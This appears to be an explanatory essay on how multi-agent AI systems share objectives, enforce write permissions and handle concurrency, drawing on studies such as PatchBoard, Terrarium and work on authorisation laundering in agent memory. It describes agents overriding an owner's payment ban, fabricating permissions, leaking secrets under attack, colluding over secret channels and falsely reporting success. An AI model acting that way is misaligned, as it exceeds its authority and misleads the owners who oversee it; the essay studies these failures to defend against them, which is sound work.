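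Cursor's planners also lacked a common view, so two of them would sometimes build the same thing in different ways without knowing about each other. In one attempt to build SQLite with the old system, the agents produced 54 code packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. They accumulated more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Cursor paused the run in its second hour.

The July version therefore brought back some shared documents. Planners record design decisions in common files, and code that relies on a decision contains a link to it, which the compiler checks. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the files. Agents also leave lessons for their successors in a folder called the Field Guide. Every agent, including workers, gets the guide's index when it starts. The agents decide what goes into the guide, and a line limit keeps it short.

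With the same model, Grok 4.5, the new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and settled on nine packages. Across four combinations of models, it passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite within four hours, while the old system passed 11% to 77%. Every combination later reached 100%. But Cursor had also introduced new version-control software, a neutral agent to settle conflicts, several kinds of reviewer and new prompts for planners. The shared documents probably helped, since they address duplication directly, but the experiment can't show by how much.

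Current products use both approaches. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* announced Cursor's Projects in September 2026, in which one coordinator keeps the context of a job for months and delegates tasks to thousands of subagents. In November, Cursor added a workspace that a team of people can share with their agents, according to Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a team of agents that coordinate on a shared message board, with a separate agent to check their work. According to Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents*, a slightly wrong assumption at the start can ruin the final result, so those agents propose a plan and wait before they begin.

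The two sides are partly arguing about different material. Lin objects to filling a worker's context with plans and details from the rest of the project, which could run to thousands of pages. The owner's limits might take up three lines. A worker could get those lines word for word, as it gets the index of the Field Guide, without learning how the planners have divided the work. The agent with the payment tool could then compare its instruction with what the owner wrote. Lin doesn't report trying this, so it's unclear whether workers would act on the owner's limits when their planner's instruction conflicted with them.

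## Who may write to the shared objective

Giving every agent the owner's limits word for word helps only if no one else has changed them. In the vendor job, suppose the agents finish their checks at eleven at night. Every invoice matches, two suppliers offer a discount for payment by midnight, and the owner is asleep. The agent that ran the checks opens the shared record and changes "pay nothing until I approve" to "approval assumed once checks pass". The agent with the payment tool reads the record, sees that the checks have passed, and pays.

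The edit was an attempt to help, and the payment agent followed the record exactly. The mistake happened when the store accepted the edit.

### Five write rules

A store could apply any of these rules to the midnight edit. "Record keeper" here means a single agent with sole write access.

| Rule | What happens to the edit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent may edit | It replaces the owner's limit | One agent's mistake becomes every agent's instruction |
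| One agent keeps the record | The store rejects it, unless the record keeper makes it | The record keeper can be slow, and its own mistakes go through |
| Agents may add entries but not change them | It appears below the owner's limit, which stays | Readers have to work out which entry counts |
| Agents propose and the principal approves | It waits until the owner wakes up | Delay, and demands on the owner's attention |
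| Only the principal writes | The store rejects it | The owner has to make every correction |

Free editing worked in Hearsay-II because rival guesses could expose a bad entry, but a ban on payments has no rivals.

With a record keeper, fewer agents can make this mistake. But the others can still send it requests, so it has to judge whether the owner really approved a request marked "approval assumed". The record keeper would probably be the lead agent, which may already have dropped the limit when it handed out the work.

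An append-only record preserves the owner's words because agents can add entries but not change or delete existing ones. LbMAS's cleaner could not have deleted the ban from such a record. However, many readers treat the latest entry as the current one, so for them a new entry has the same effect as an overwrite. The store can prevent this by treating only the owner's entries as limits, but then only the owner can set limits, even though agents can still add entries.

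Approval works well if there are few proposals. An owner who gets sixty a day, mostly about which supplier to check next, may well approve the one about payments without reading it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions usually approve rules instead of individual actions. It proposes a "delegation envelope" inside which agents act alone. They ask at its boundary, and outside it they either escalate or do nothing. The vendor job's owner might approve all payments under $500 to twelve named suppliers whose documents match, and decide only on the rest.

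### A record with four fields

Since goals, plans and results need different handling, the record can have separate fields, each with its own rule:

| Field | Example | Who may write |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Check pending vendor payments against purchase orders and delivery records, flag anything odd, and prepare a batch | Only the owner |
| Limits | Pay nothing until I approve | The owner. Agents may add stricter limits as separate entries |
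| Plan | Agent B checks deliveries, then agent C drafts the batch | The lead agent, while workers update the status of their own tasks |
| Findings | Invoice 211 has no delivery record | Any agent may add entries, but not change another agent's |

The owner's approval belongs in the limits field, not among the tasks in the plan, because it changes what the agents may do. The approval should name the batch and the total so that nobody can add a vendor afterwards.

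An agent that cannot write to the limits field can still write "approval assumed once checks pass" in the plan or the findings, and the payment agent may accept it as true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action and warns against treating an earlier agent's output as proof of authorisation. In the vendor job, the payment tool itself could check the limits field for the owner's approval and refuse to pay without it. The tool is an ordinary program, so a persuasive sentence elsewhere in the record would not affect it.

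### False approvals in agents' own notes

Agents quite often create such false approvals by accident. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested this with pairs of language models in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. One model, the writer, read a company's history and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. The other, the executor, received only that memory and a request. There was no attacker. Executors given a fully correct memory made no mistakes, so the experimenters could trace later errors to the memory.

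In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches only. Later, an entry in the purchasing system happens to list the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds refreshments to the permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments.

Writers that updated a structured memory after each new block of history falsely recorded permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. Executors acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. When the experimenters corrected the memory and repeated the requests, one unauthorised action occurred in 390 trials.

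Executors carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests on average when the memory had been updated step by step, but only 0.8% when the writer had read the whole history at once. The cases were synthetic and the writers did not include the strongest current models, so rates in real use may be lower. Still, the result is a good reason to store the owner's limits in the owner's words and not let agents rewrite them.

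The writers also wrongly treated the agents' own activity as permission. When the experimenters added the executor's log to the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log. When the experimenters added neutral messages instead, the writers created four.

Telling the writers to record only permissions from an authorised approver cut unauthorised actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing, but raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the instruction led to more malformed updates, which the memory rejected, so permissions that should have ended stayed in force.

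### Narrowing a limit and widening it

Agents need to add some limits themselves. For example, an agent that discovers a disputed invoice should be able to block its payment immediately, without waiting for the owner. Wrongly blocking a payment makes it late, which is less harmful than wrongly lifting a limit, because the money may then be lost.

Narrowing also stays safe however many agents do it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the condition for passing authority from a parent *p* to a child *c*:

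Perm(*c*) ⊆ Perm(*p*)

Scope(*c*) ⊆ Scope(*p*)

*B*(*c*) ≤ *B*remaining(*p*)

*t*end(*c*) ≤ *t*end(*p*)

A child agent's permissions and scope must lie within its parent's, its budget must not exceed what the parent has left, and its authority must not outlast the parent's. If the owner approves $50,000 of payments until Friday, the lead agent can let another agent pay out $10,000 until Wednesday, but not until Sunday. If the lead agent gives several agents budgets at once, their total must also stay within what it has left, because six agents with $10,000 each could spend $60,000, which is more than the owner approved.

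Each agent passes on no more authority than it received, so even the tenth agent in a chain has no more than the owner gave. An agent that leaves a ban on payments out of a handoff breaks this condition, because it passes on more authority than it has.

Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but sentences are harder to compare. An agent might read "Approval assumed once checks pass" as a stricter rule because it mentions an extra condition, although it removes the need for the owner to approve. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that narrowing a scope requires a way to order scopes by meaning, and that this ordering depends on the domain.

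The vendor record can avoid the comparison by keeping every agent's limit as a separate entry and requiring a payment to satisfy all of them. If the owner's limits allow the set of actions *A*, and the agents' added limits allow *A*₁ to *Aₙ*, the permitted actions are

*A* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Aₙ*

This set can never be larger than *A*. If an agent adds the midnight sentence as a new limit, the owner's ban still applies and nobody gets paid. The payment software has to combine the entries, though, because a language model reading the same list might treat the newer sentence as an exception to the older one.

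Access credentials can apply the same principle outside the record. A macaroon is a digital token to which an agent can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a named recipient, before passing it on. Cryptography prevents later agents from expanding the permissions, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), though a model may still choose the wrong permissions at the start. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests also controlling which permissions an agent may pass on. These ideas are fairly new for AI agents, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

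The argument for letting agents narrow things applies only to limits on what they may do. An agent that narrows a required task from "check every invoice" to "check invoices over $1,000" lets more bad invoices through, so agents should not be able to narrow or widen the goal field. A faulty agent could also stop the whole job by adding the limit "pay nobody", so the owner needs to see who added each limit and be able to remove it.

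### Biba's integrity model

The principle that less trusted sources must not write to more trusted records is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba formalised it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In its strict version, a program may not write to data above its own level or read data below it.

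In the vendor job, the owner would have the highest level, the agents a middle one, and suppliers' emails and invoices the lowest. The rule against writing upwards would prevent the midnight edit. But the rule against reading downwards would make the job impossible, because the agents have to read invoices.

Biba's report also contains a more flexible "low-water-mark" policy, which lets a program read less trusted data but then lowers the program's own trust level to match. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies this idea to agents' memories. If an agent writes a summary based on the owner's instructions and a supplier's email, the summary gets the supplier's trust level, and only the owner can raise it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires two independent principals to raise an entry's authority, so an attacker who controls only one account cannot raise it.

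A rule like this can block a lot of legitimate work. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that went through also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions because they also cited a colleague, and it missed some false ones because a writer can cite the right person and still misstate the permission.

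Another design tested used an append-only log, from which ordinary code worked out the current permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%. A language model still had to extract each change from the history, and it often missed one. An owner who writes directly to the limits field avoids that step.

Biba's model also prevents a program from calling on a more trusted one. This matters for the record keeper because other agents effectively have write access too if it makes every edit they request.

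### PatchBoard and checks before an edit applies

*PatchBoard* shows how software can enforce write rules field by field. At the start of a job, a language model called the Architect turns the user's request into a blueprint containing a schema (a description of the fields and the kind of value each may hold), the fields each agent may read and write, and the rules for which agent runs next. An ordinary program called the kernel then controls the shared record.

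Agents cannot change the record themselves. They submit a patch, which is a short list of operations such as "replace the value in this field with that one". The kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy and accepts it only if every part of this condition holds:

Accept = Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, *W*) ∧ Applies(*S*, Δ) ∧ Valid(*S*′) ∧ Inv(*S*, Δ, *S*′)

Δ is the patch, *W* is the set of fields this agent may write, *S* is the current record, and *S*′ is the copy with the patch applied. The patch must have the right format, change only fields in *W*, and apply without an error. *S*′ must then satisfy the schema and any further rules about the record as a whole, which PatchBoard calls invariants.

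In the vendor job, a patch that changed the owner's limit would fail the Auth check, and one that put "about twelve hundred" in an amount field would fail the Valid check. An invariant could require the batch total to equal the sum of its payments. Agents can add and replace values but cannot remove them by default. The kernel logs both accepted and rejected patches, so the owner could see that an agent had tried to lift the ban.

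The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. Each system made 630 attempts with the same model, Qwen-plus:

| System | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 (84.6%) | 45,500 |
| Flock, a blackboard system | 388 (61.6%) | 64,200 |
| LangGraph, with a supervisor and three subagents | 194 (30.8%) | 368,300 |

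Write permissions may account for little of this lead. The largest drops came from removing the whole patch-and-schema interface or the limits on how much of the record each agent sees. The smallest view tested, 1,000 characters, gave the best results.

A separate test is more relevant to the owner's limits. The experimenters introduced 200 faults of each kind into PatchBoard and two simpler blackboards, and measured how often the fault entered the record:

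| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorised write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The structured blackboard stopped most badly formed entries but let through about half of the unauthorised writes. Requiring a format therefore does little by itself to enforce the owner's limit on who may write. PatchBoard let through no unauthorised writes, as a working permission check should.

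The 43% is the important weakness. "Delivery confirmed" is valid under the schema whether or not the goods arrived. If an agent that may write to the delivery field wrongly confirms a delivery, the kernel accepts the entry and the next agent puts the invoice in the batch. In a further test on 240 factual questions, PatchBoard answered about as accurately as the other two systems, but Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

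The schema cannot check what a limit means either, so it accepts both "Pay nothing until I approve" and "approval assumed once checks pass". Only the permission check distinguishes them, based on who is writing, and the Architect sets those permissions. The kernel checks that the fields in the blueprint exist, but not that the right agents may write to them. If the Architect gave the checking agent write access to the limits field, the kernel would allow the midnight edit.

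PatchBoard's designers hand-write the template that every blueprint must fit, so they could use it to reserve the goal and limits for the owner. The Architect would still design the other fields for each job, which seems worth keeping because task-specific schemas worked better than fixed ones in the tests.

Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, add a check on where a patch gets its values. A patch can copy from one field to another, so an agent could copy bank details it is not allowed to see into a field it can write to. PatchOptic therefore gives each step a list of fields that its patches may copy from. When one agent delegates to another, none of PatchOptic's lists can grow.

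With GPT-5-mini, confidential values leaked in 26 to 32% of runs when the agent saw the whole record, and in 0.2% with PatchOptic. Nearly all of the reduction came from restricting what the agent saw, since leaks fell to 0.7% even without the checks on patches. A restricted view should still include the owner's limits.

Bai and Cai assume that whoever set the permissions did so correctly. They acknowledge that an agent can still write a wrong value that meets all the rules.

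### Provenance, visibility and old facts

When a false claim does get in, the owner needs to find out where it came from. Provenance is a record of who wrote an entry, when, and on what basis. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, make it part of every write:

*w* = (*a*, *c*, *s*, *t*, *p*)

Here *a* is the agent, *c* the content, *s* the scope (who may see the entry), *t* its place in time, and *p* the provenance. They tested these controls on MemClaw, a commercial service their group built, and did not compare it with any other service.

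The provenance test used 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry named the one it came from. All 50 chains could be reconstructed with the correct writers, and a typical lookup took about 0.3 seconds. An owner could trace a wrong payment from the batch to the entry "delivery confirmed", and from there to a supplier's email. The chain would not show whether the email was true, and it relies on agents naming their sources honestly.

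MemClaw makes it harder for an agent to lie about who it is by taking the agent's identity from its access key and discarding any name the agent supplies. A store that did this for every writer would record "Approved, signed the owner" under the agent that wrote it. Without a protection like this, a rule that only the owner may write to a field would be useless.

An entry's scope may be one agent, a team, the whole organisation or a specially restricted group. In the vendor job, every agent should see the limits, but only the payment agent needs the bank details. The test showed that an agent with a low trust level could fetch another team's entry by its ID, because the software identified the agent but did not use the result. After a fix, none of 36 such requests succeeded. The test also found that 72 of 164 searches that should have excluded a particular entry returned it.

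The third control replaces old facts. If two entries give different values for something that can have only one, such as the region where a service runs, MemClaw marks the newer entry as current and the older one as outdated. This worked in all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both entries. But MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 writes, mostly because a filter for duplicates ran first. Contradictions often have almost the same wording as the entries they contradict. If the owner wrote "batch 14 is approved" and later "batch 14 is not approved", such a filter might discard the second entry.

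It makes sense for new findings, such as a corrected delivery date, to replace old ones. Applying the same rule to limits would be dangerous, because an agent's "approved" at 11 p.m. would replace the owner's "not approved" from noon. The current entry for a limit should be the owner's latest, even if agents have written newer ones.

### Terrarium and untrustworthy participants

Most of these examples involve well-meaning agents. *Terrarium* is a test environment for studying what happens when an agent is misaligned or controlled by an attacker. Its agents have private information and coordinate through append-only blackboards on tasks such as scheduling meetings. Each task has a scoring function, so researchers can measure how much damage a misaligned or compromised agent does.

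The attack tests used meeting scheduling with ten agents running GPT-4.1-mini, which normally scored 81.8 out of 100. With one adversarial agent, the score was 81.7. When an outsider tampered with the agents' messages, it fell to 80.8 after one attempt and 79.1 after three. The paper concludes that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but a drop of 0.1 points hardly supports that. Even the largest drop, 2.7 points, is small compared with the 5 to 10 point variation in scores.

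Two other attacks worked every time. In one, agents revealed private information that their instructions told them to keep secret. In the other, an attacker added more text than the agents' context windows could hold. The second attack shows a weakness of append-only records. The owner's limit stays in the store, but agents cannot use it if the board is too long to read. A separate limits field that only the owner can fill would stay short, but limits that agents add would need a maximum length.

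Terrarium's objective is in the scoring function, where no participant can edit it, so these results cover only damage to plans and messages. An attacker who could rewrite the objective might do far more harm. *Colosseum* (2026) has since used Terrarium to study whether agents collude when they have a secret channel.

### When the objective itself is wrong

Locking the objective prevents agents from correcting the owner's mistakes. The owner might ask for the September payments when all the open invoices are from November, or require approval from a manager who has left. An agent that notices the error could otherwise fix it quickly, but the store would reject the edit.

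However, an agent needs only read access to notice the mistake and somewhere to write to report it. It can add a finding that all the open invoices are from November, and the software can send this to the owner. Meanwhile, the agents can hold back the batch and collect the delivery records, which they will need in any case. If they need more authority, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority. The owner then corrects the wording, and the original stays in the history.

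This reply is weaker when the owner is away and waiting does harm. If the electricity company will cut off the business at midnight, a flag in the findings is not much help. The owner can plan for some of these cases by naming a deputy or writing a limited exception in advance, such as "if I don't answer by ten, pay the electricity bill, up to $2,000". The exception gives the agents more authority, but the owner has chosen to grant it.

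Nobody can foresee every case, so the agents will sometimes wait when the owner would have wanted them to act. For vendor payments, waiting by mistake usually does less harm than acting by mistake. Where delay is more dangerous, as with an overheating machine, the owner should give the agents more authority from the start. The owner also has to read the agents' flags, and is much less likely to do so if they raise one for every small doubt.

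## Stale reads, conflicting writes and revised goals

Anything an agent has read from a shared workspace can go out of date while the agent works. Two agents in the vendor job might edit the draft payment batch like this:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Batch in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the batch | | Invoices 208 to 211 |
| 10:01 | | Reads the batch | Invoices 208 to 211 |
| 10:04 | | Removes invoice 211, which the supplier disputes, and saves | Invoices 208 to 210 |
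| 10:06 | Adds invoice 212 and saves | | Invoices 208 to 212 |

A stale read means acting on a value that has changed in the store since the agent read it, as agent A does at 10:06. A lost update is a write that another agent silently overwrites. Agent B's correction is lost because agent A saves its whole copy of the batch, which puts the disputed invoice back. Both agents act sensibly on what they have read, and neither gets an error message.

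A stale read can do damage even if no agent overwrites anything. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on a live server cluster where a faulty update had put several services on a bad software version. Agent A listed the affected services to repair. At 4.5 seconds, agent B looked up the version of one of these services, and at 6.1 seconds it created a trial copy of that service with the same bad version. Agent A repaired everything on its list at 8.2 seconds, but the list didn't include the trial copy, which was created after the list was made. Both agents reported success, and the trial copy stayed on the bad version, ready to receive real users at the next release.

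If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up on the good version. Serializability, a standard from database engineering, requires agents working at the same time to leave the same result as if they had worked one after another, in some order. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own files to edit would not have prevented the mistake.

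### Why language models make it worse

Databases have had these problems for decades, but a database program usually reads, calculates and writes within a fraction of a second. Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that a language model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it. Other agents can change the value several times in that time.

The context window adds a second problem because, according to Lyu and colleagues, a value stays there as the agent first read it, and the model treats it as a fixed premise at every later step. The agent learns of a change only if the software makes it reread the value or sends it a message. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) measured how much agents rely on earlier readings. When agents running GPT-4o-mini referred to a shared entry, they had fetched it in the same step only 26.1% of the time.

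Agents also read a great deal. An agent looking for one function may search a whole code repository, and a later change to any of those files could matter. Most such changes don't, so a method that treats every change as a conflict will flag many that are harmless.

### Locks

A lock reserves an entry. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same entry, but a write lock excludes all other agents. If agent A had taken a write lock on the batch at 10:00, agent B would have waited five minutes, until 10:06, and then removed invoice 211 from the new version, so both changes would have survived.

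A deadlock occurs when, for example, agent A has locked the invoices and needs the batch, while agent B has locked the batch and needs the invoices, so neither can continue. Lyu and colleagues tested locks on ten pairs of tasks, ten times each, with agents that kept their locks until they had finished. The agents read widely at the start, so each soon needed to change something that the other had locked for reading. There were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and each time the software had to undo one agent's work and restart that agent. On average, the pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as they did by taking turns.

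Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, faced the same problem when they prepared Hearsay-II for a computer with many processors. A knowledge source could lock single entries or a whole region of the blackboard, such as one level for part of the recording. A region lock also stopped other knowledge sources from adding entries there. A region lock on the cluster would have kept agent B from creating the trial copy while agent A was making repairs.

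Fennell and Lesser simulated the system with 16 processors and found that it kept the equivalent of only about four busy. When they removed the locks and provided more processors than the system could use, the figure was about 12. The second run also received the whole recording at once instead of at the speed of speech. But in a similar pair of runs with locks, providing the recording at once raised the figure only from 5.3 to 5.6, so the locks probably explain most of the gap.

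At most 6% of lock requests had to wait, but the waits were long because many knowledge sources locked a large region when they started and released it only when they finished. With 16 processors, a wait lasted about two seconds, roughly the running time of a knowledge source. A language model that holds a lock while it generates a response can block other agents for minutes.

### Version checks

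Optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor tried after its shared lock failed, avoids these waits. In its simplest form, each entry has a version number that goes up by one with every accepted write. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of the batch. B saves first, which creates version 8. When A then tries to replace version 7, the store rejects the write, and A has to read the batch again.

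A store that checks only the entry an agent is writing prevents lost updates but misses many stale reads. For example, an agent might write a cash forecast based on the old batch. The store accepts the write because the agent changes only the forecast, whose version number is still current. To catch the stale read, the store needs a list of everything the agent has read.

Khan's system, S-Bus, builds that list automatically, so agents don't have to declare what they read. Agents fetch entries from a server through ordinary web requests, and the server logs which version each agent received. When an agent writes, the server compares the log with the current versions and rejects the write if any of the other entries the agent fetched has changed.

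Khan tested S-Bus with four agents planning a data pipeline. Each agent designed one component and read the plans for all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 accepted writes followed a stale read, compared with none of 638 with it on. The design guarantees the second result for reads in the log, so the first is more informative. It shows how quickly four agents make one another's information out of date. The drawback of the check is that it rejected about as many writes as it accepted.

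Khan also reports that four agents writing to one shared entry silently overwrote each other in 20 of 20 trials when the last write won. The evidence is thin, because the section Khan cites for this describes a different study. But another experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Four agents made 40 contributions per trial to a shared entry, and only 10 survived when the last write won. All 40 survived when S-Bus made agents retry.

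Retries can also run out. If a write fails with probability *c*, and each attempt is independent, the chance of success within *K* attempts is

1 − *cᴷ*

With 16 agents writing to the same entry, Khan measured *c*, the chance that an attempt fails, at 0.856. At that rate, a write would succeed within five attempts, the default limit in S-Bus, about 54% of the time. Khan gives 47%, which is closer to the 46% chance that all five fail. Reaching a 95% chance of success would take about 19 attempts.

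The evidence that these checks improve the finished work is weaker. Khan did not measure the quality of the pipeline plans. In a separate software task where each agent had its own part, a language-model judge rated all 600 results coherent, 300 with the check and 300 without it. When four agents wrote to one shared entry, the judge found contradictions in more results with the check (all 90) than without it (77 of 90). A plausible explanation is that retrying let in more of the conflicting contributions, though Khan had not validated the judge against human ratings. Khan recommends that agents take turns in such cases.

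S-Bus also fails to detect two problems. Its log cannot include an entry that didn't exist when the agent looked, so it would not have caught agent A's incomplete list of services. The second problem matters more for goals. S-Bus checks the version number attached to a write, but that number does not prove that the agent's reasoning used that version. In one experiment, an agent stopped fetching a shared entry after the fifth step and worked from a copy made at the start, but its writes still passed the check because it submitted them with the current version number.

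### Separate copies and shared files

Many coding systems avoid conflicts during the work by giving each agent its own copy of the files, called a worktree, and merging the copies at the end. No agent has to wait for another or retry, but conflicts can go unnoticed at least until the merge, when the agents may already have built a lot on incompatible assumptions. Git detects different edits to the same line, but it can miss conflicts between edits to different lines. If one agent renames a function while another writes new code that calls it by its old name, the edits can merge cleanly and still break the program.

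Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, compared worktrees with a shared folder protected by version checks. In their system, STORM, a manager divides the work among four agents, called engineers. If *S* is the set of files an engineer has read, STORM accepts a write only if

*v*seen(*g*) = *v*now(*g*) for every file *g* in *S*

When STORM rejects an engineer's edit, it sends the engineer the file's current text, the changes since the engineer last read it, and a list of any other files that have changed. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that engineer so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's work. Engineers leave comments explaining the purpose of their code, because version numbers don't show when two agents have made incompatible assumptions.

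The main benchmark was Commit0-Lite, in which agents write code for 16 software libraries. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of tests passed for each library, averaged across libraries. The second is the percentage of all tests passed, so libraries with thousands of tests dominate it.

| Model | Single agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 63.8 / 24.6 | 82.5 / 46.2 |
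| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 70.5 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 / 26.8 | 44.0 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

STORM beat worktrees with all three models on both measures. It also passed more of the tests overall than a single agent, but with Qwen and DeepSeek the single agent had the higher average per library. STORM's advantage over a single agent therefore seems to lie in large libraries, where there is more work to divide.

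The single agent also had a much smaller budget. With Claude, STORM cost $292, while the reported cost per point implies about $66 for the single agent and $212 for worktrees. Some of STORM's lead over the single agent may come from doing more work. Its lead over worktrees is harder to explain that way, since both used four engineers.

With STORM, raising the maximum number of engineers from two to eight increased the share of all tests passed from 38.2% to 69.7%, for a little over twice the cost and about the same running time.

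Worktrees still seem better than sharing files without any control. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, the coding system that Liu and colleagues used for their worktree comparison. It scored 63.3% with worktrees, 55.5% without isolation, and 57.2% with one agent. But Liu and colleagues also tried a shared folder protected only by an instruction to stay within assigned files, and with Claude this did about as well as worktrees.

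Separate copies don't work for actions on the outside world. An agent can edit a private copy of the payment batch and merge the changes later, but paying a vendor takes money out of the real bank account.

### Change notices

The software can send an agent a message when something the agent has read changes, instead of blocking the agent or rejecting its work. Fennell and Lesser built an early form of this into Hearsay-II. A knowledge source could tag any entry it relied on and continue working. If another knowledge source changed that entry, the system sent a warning. Before writing anything, the first knowledge source had to lock the tagged entries and check for warnings.

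Tags interfered least with other knowledge sources, but they required the most computation and were the hardest to program. A knowledge source that abandoned a line of search had to remove all the tags it had placed along the way. Most of the knowledge sources in the simulation therefore used locks.

A language model can read a warning and decide what to do about it, which saves much of that programming. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, relies on this:

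1. Each agent gets a fixed place in an order before work begins.
2. When an agent reads a value, it gets the value left by the agents before it in the order, as far as they have got.
3. If an earlier agent then changes that value, the later agent receives a notice before its next step. It decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected actions.
4. If two writes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes the later agent's write and applies both in the right order. Each tool prepares a way to undo its action before it acts.

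CoAgent prevents endless corrections by putting agents in a fixed order and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each were notified of the other's changes, they would keep halving forever. In CoAgent, only the second agent is notified, so it corrects its number once and stops.

Lyu and colleagues ran the case of the trial copy under each method:

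| Method | Time (seconds) | Version on the trial copy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Good |
| No coordination | 31.8 | Bad |
| Locks | 53.1 | Good |
| Version check, restarting the agent on conflict | 63.7 | Good |
| CoAgent's notices | 32.8 | Good |

The version check forced agent B to throw away about 32 seconds of work. When agent B received a notice instead, it looked up the version again, saw that only one setting on the trial copy was wrong, and changed it.

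Across all ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Restarting an agent after a failed version check was 0.93 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. S-Bus and STORM should waste less, because they reject a single write instead of restarting the agent. Without any coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of tasks that would conflict, so that figure does not indicate how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work.

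In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notice and wrongly judged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect stronger models to do better. Even a much lower error rate would be worrying for notices that the owner has withdrawn approval for a payment.

Payments are also a problem because no tool can undo them. CoAgent therefore holds back any action that can't be undone until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This would keep a vendor from being paid before one of those agents discovers a dispute, but the owner could still change their mind after the payment, since they have no place in the order and can post a change at any time.

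### Are these failures really about concurrency?

In a paper that appeared online in August 2026, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication or coordination are concurrency failures. Besides stale reads and lost updates, they describe a "stale correction", in which one agent announces a plan and a second corrects it after a third has already started on the original. More discussion would not help, because the correction was clear but arrived too late.

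Yang and colleagues support the argument with failure counts from earlier studies. In one, 36.9% of failures came from misalignment between agents. In another, 37.2% came from submitting an answer too early and 29.9% from failing to agree. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to stale reads, missing synchronisation and conflicting states, but the categories alone don't establish the cause. An agent can also submit too early because it misjudges its own progress, as the single agent in Cursor's first browser experiment did when it kept announcing success.

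A fairer test, based on serializability, is whether the failure would have disappeared if the agents had taken turns. Some of Cursor's problems would have. Agents that misused or waited for a shared lock would not have needed one, and planners that built the same component in different ways would probably have found the first version before starting a second.

Taking turns would not have made Cursor's agents take on the hard tasks they avoided, or clarified Cursor's vague instructions. Cursor's experience supports the claim that many failures are concurrency problems, but a different problem led Cursor to introduce planners.

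Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changing information, and accept that other systems may have more trouble with reasoning or planning. They also don't think database methods will work for agents unchanged, because agents would hold locks too long and retries would waste too much of the computation used for reasoning.

### When the owner revises the goal

An agent can also make a stale read of the owner's limits. Suppose version 3 of the vendor job's limits approves batch 14:

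- **12:30:** The payment agent reads version 3 and starts its final checks.
- **1:00:** The owner learns that one supplier's bank details may be false, and posts version 4: "Approval withdrawn. Pay nothing."
- **1:05:** The agent finishes its checks and pays the whole batch under version 3.
- **1:06:** The agent tries to record the payments. The store finds that the limits have changed since the agent read them, and rejects the write.

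The version check worked as designed, but it didn't protect the owner's money because it applies only to writes in the store, and the payment went through the bank. Because the check rejected the report of the payment, the store still lists the batch as unpaid, and another agent might pay it again. A store should therefore always accept reports of actions already taken, regardless of which version of the goal they were taken under.

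To stop the payment, the check has to come at the moment of acting. The payment tool's check for the owner's approval would be enough in this case. If the agent also sent the tool the version number of the limits it worked from, the tool could pay only if

*v*read = *v*now, and the current limits approve this batch and this total

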